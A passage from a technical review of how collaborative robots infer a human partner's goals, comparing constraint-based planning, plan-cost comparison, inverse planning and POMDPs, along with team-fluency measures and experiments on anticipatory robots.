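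A robot that acts only above a fixed confidence threshold can wait forever if Alice does nothing, because her inaction gives it no new evidence. A robot using a POMDP can also wait forever. For example, if it thinks Alice has a 50% chance of moving in each period, and each period of delay subtracts 0.3 points, waiting for her container is worth slightly more than asking at once. If she doesn't move, the robot's belief is unchanged, so it waits again.

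The designer can fix this by including in the hidden state whether Alice is waiting for the robot. If the robot starts with a 10% probability that she is, that probability rises to 18% after one period without movement and 31% after two. Asking is then worth more than waiting longer, so the robot asks.

### What each approach needs and guarantees

The table compares typical versions of the approaches. Each guarantee holds only if the designer's inputs are right.

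| Approach | What the designer supplies | Computing before the task | Computing during the task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints (Pike) | A team plan with its alternatives, timing and the needs and effects of each action | Compiling the plan, sometimes for over half an hour | Usually quick checks | The robot takes no action that leaves the team without a possible way to finish |
| Comparing plan costs | Goals, priors, action costs and beta | Little | Up to two planning runs per goal after each new action | The probabilities follow the cost formula if the planner finds optimal plans |
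| Inverse planning (Boltzmann rule) | Goals, priors, action costs and beta | Often a full policy for every goal | A quick update after each action | The belief is correct if people choose as the rule predicts |
| POMDP | Goals, priors, a human model, sensor accuracy and rewards | Heavy with an offline solver, light with an online one | A lookup, or many simulations for each action | The robot earns the highest expected reward if the solver is exact |

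Only the constraint-based and POMDP approaches guarantee something about the robot's actions. The constraint-based system, Pike, guarantees that there is still a possible way to finish the task. This is weaker than the POMDP guarantee in one respect, because that way of finishing may be very unlikely.

The amount of computing also varies within an approach. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze of doors, keys and gems, the Boltzmann baseline took about 55 minutes to prepare and 0.12 seconds per step, but did no better than chance because its calculations hadn't settled on a usable policy. The limited-search model took 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds per step, and ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the baseline was faster and more accurate. Three quarters of the way through, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the limited-search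 model.

### Accuracy, timing and fluency

Goal accuracy usually measures how often the right goal ranks first, but a robot may also need to know how confident to be. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, an attacker breaks into computer servers with one of 20 possible goals. One Boltzmann baseline had the unrealistic advantage of preparing on the same sequences it was tested on. Three quarters of the way through, it always ranked the right goal first but gave it an average probability of only 53%. A robot that acted on the top-ranked goal would have done well, but one that waited for a probability of 85% would often not have acted.

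How quickly a robot guesses its partner's intent correctly matters only relative to how long the robot needs to respond. Researchers also have to decide whether to record the time of the first correct guess or the time after which every guess is correct. A robot that keeps changing its guess can score well on the first measure and still be a poor partner.

Other measures describe the team. Researchers use "fluency" for how well the partners' actions mesh. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, define several ways to measure it from the timing of a task:

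- idle time, when one partner is doing nothing
- concurrent activity, when both are working
- functional delay, the gap between one partner finishing and the other starting work that depends on it, which is negative if the second partner starts early
- concurrent inactivity, when both are doing nothing, as in the deadlock with Alice.

It is less clear which of these measures people notice. In an earlier study by Hoffman, which Isaacson and colleagues summarise, people watched simulated teams, and functional delay was most strongly linked to how fluent a team seemed. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot, showing each set to about 50 people. Most ratings barely changed. The strongest effect was that teams seemed more fluent when both partners spent less time idle together. But shared idleness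 fell only from 5.1% to 3.3% of the time in those videos, while concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49%, so the rise in concurrent activity may explain why the teams seemed more fluent.

Even a person's idle time is ambiguous. Hoffman found that viewers rated a team as more fluent when the human was idle for longer, and suggested that they saw the idle time as a chance to rest. Weiss and colleagues mostly found no such effect. Viewers in both studies were watching someone else wait, which may feel different from waiting oneself.

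### Does anticipating a partner help?

In Hoffman and Breazeal's *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (2007), people built carts with a robot in a simulated factory. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool that joined them. A reactive version of the robot waited to see which parts were there before fetching a tool. An anticipatory version kept count of which tool had been needed after each stage of assembly, then compared the expected time of fetching a tool early with that of waiting.

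The comparison depended on h, the robot's estimate of how long the person would take to bring the next part. With a simulated partner who always brought the same part, the robot began fetching the welder ahead of time on the first trial when h was 500 time units, on the fifth when h was 250, and on the sixteenth when h was 100. When the partner brought the usual part only 70% of the time, the robot kept waiting for 12 trials even with h at 250. Like the POMDP, it weighed the delay against the chance of a mistake, but it couldn't ask the person questions.

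Their later experiment, in *Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2010), used a real robotic lamp. The person moved between three places on a workbench, and the lamp had to shine the right colour on each. As they repeated the same eight steps, the lamp needed less evidence to respond to a move it expected. At first it responded only when the person's hand came within 20 centimetres of a place, but after eight consistent trials it responded at 60 centimetres.

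The table compares the anticipating robots with the reactive ones. In the factory study, the timings come from 27 people and the ratings from all 32 who took part. The lamp study had 33 people, and the timings for a few of them are incomplete.

| Measure | Simulated factory | Robotic lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | Shorter, but not significantly | 15% shorter in total |
| Best time | Significantly shorter | Significantly shorter |
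| Robot's functional delay | 29% shorter | 24% shorter |
| Person's idle time | No significant difference | 36% instead of 46% |
| Robot's contribution to fluency (out of 7) | 5.7 instead of 4.1 | 6.1 instead of 4.7 |
| Trust in the robot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the factory study, ratings improved much more clearly than average time did. Hoffman and Breazeal think the robot had too few carts to learn from, partly because some people varied their building order to find out how the robot worked. In the lamp study, people who worked with the anticipating robot also criticised themselves more, which a fluency rating would not measure.

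In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016), a robot arm used people's gaze to predict which of 12 fruits they would order for a smoothie. It responded about 2.5 seconds faster on average than a robot that waited for the spoken order. It started planning a movement when its confidence reached 0.36 and started moving at 0.43, going further towards the fruit as its confidence rose. It didn't grasp the fruit until the person had spoken, so it could recover easily from a wrong guess.

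Hoffman and colleagues report that other researchers have replicated the benefits of anticipation, and Liu and colleagues found them in an online game even when the robot was often wrong. This is good evidence that anticipation helps when people repeat a task or when the robot can easily correct its mistakes. The evidence doesn't favour any of the four approaches, because these experiments mainly compared robots that predicted with robots that didn't.

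### Tests of more than one approach

Direct comparisons are rare and usually cover methods within one approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two kinds of inverse planning and generated some of the test behaviour with the same limited-search model that their program used to interpret it. Zhang and Williams compared Epistemic Pike with Pike, both of which use constraints.

Ghose and colleagues came closer to testing the approaches against each other. They compared elimination with a Bayesian filter, but their two robots also differed in how they chose actions. Freedman, Levine and their colleagues tried both Riker and the method of Ramírez and Geffner in one paper, but on different tasks.

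No published test seems to compare all four approaches on the same task. Such a test would be hard to make fair, because the approaches need different inputs. Pike's plan already contains the acceptable ways to combine the partners' actions, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's planner has to find them. A POMDP's input includes a penalty for every mistake, which the other two don't use. Researchers could give each design team the same task description, recordings of people and preparation time, then measure how well each robot worked with new partners.
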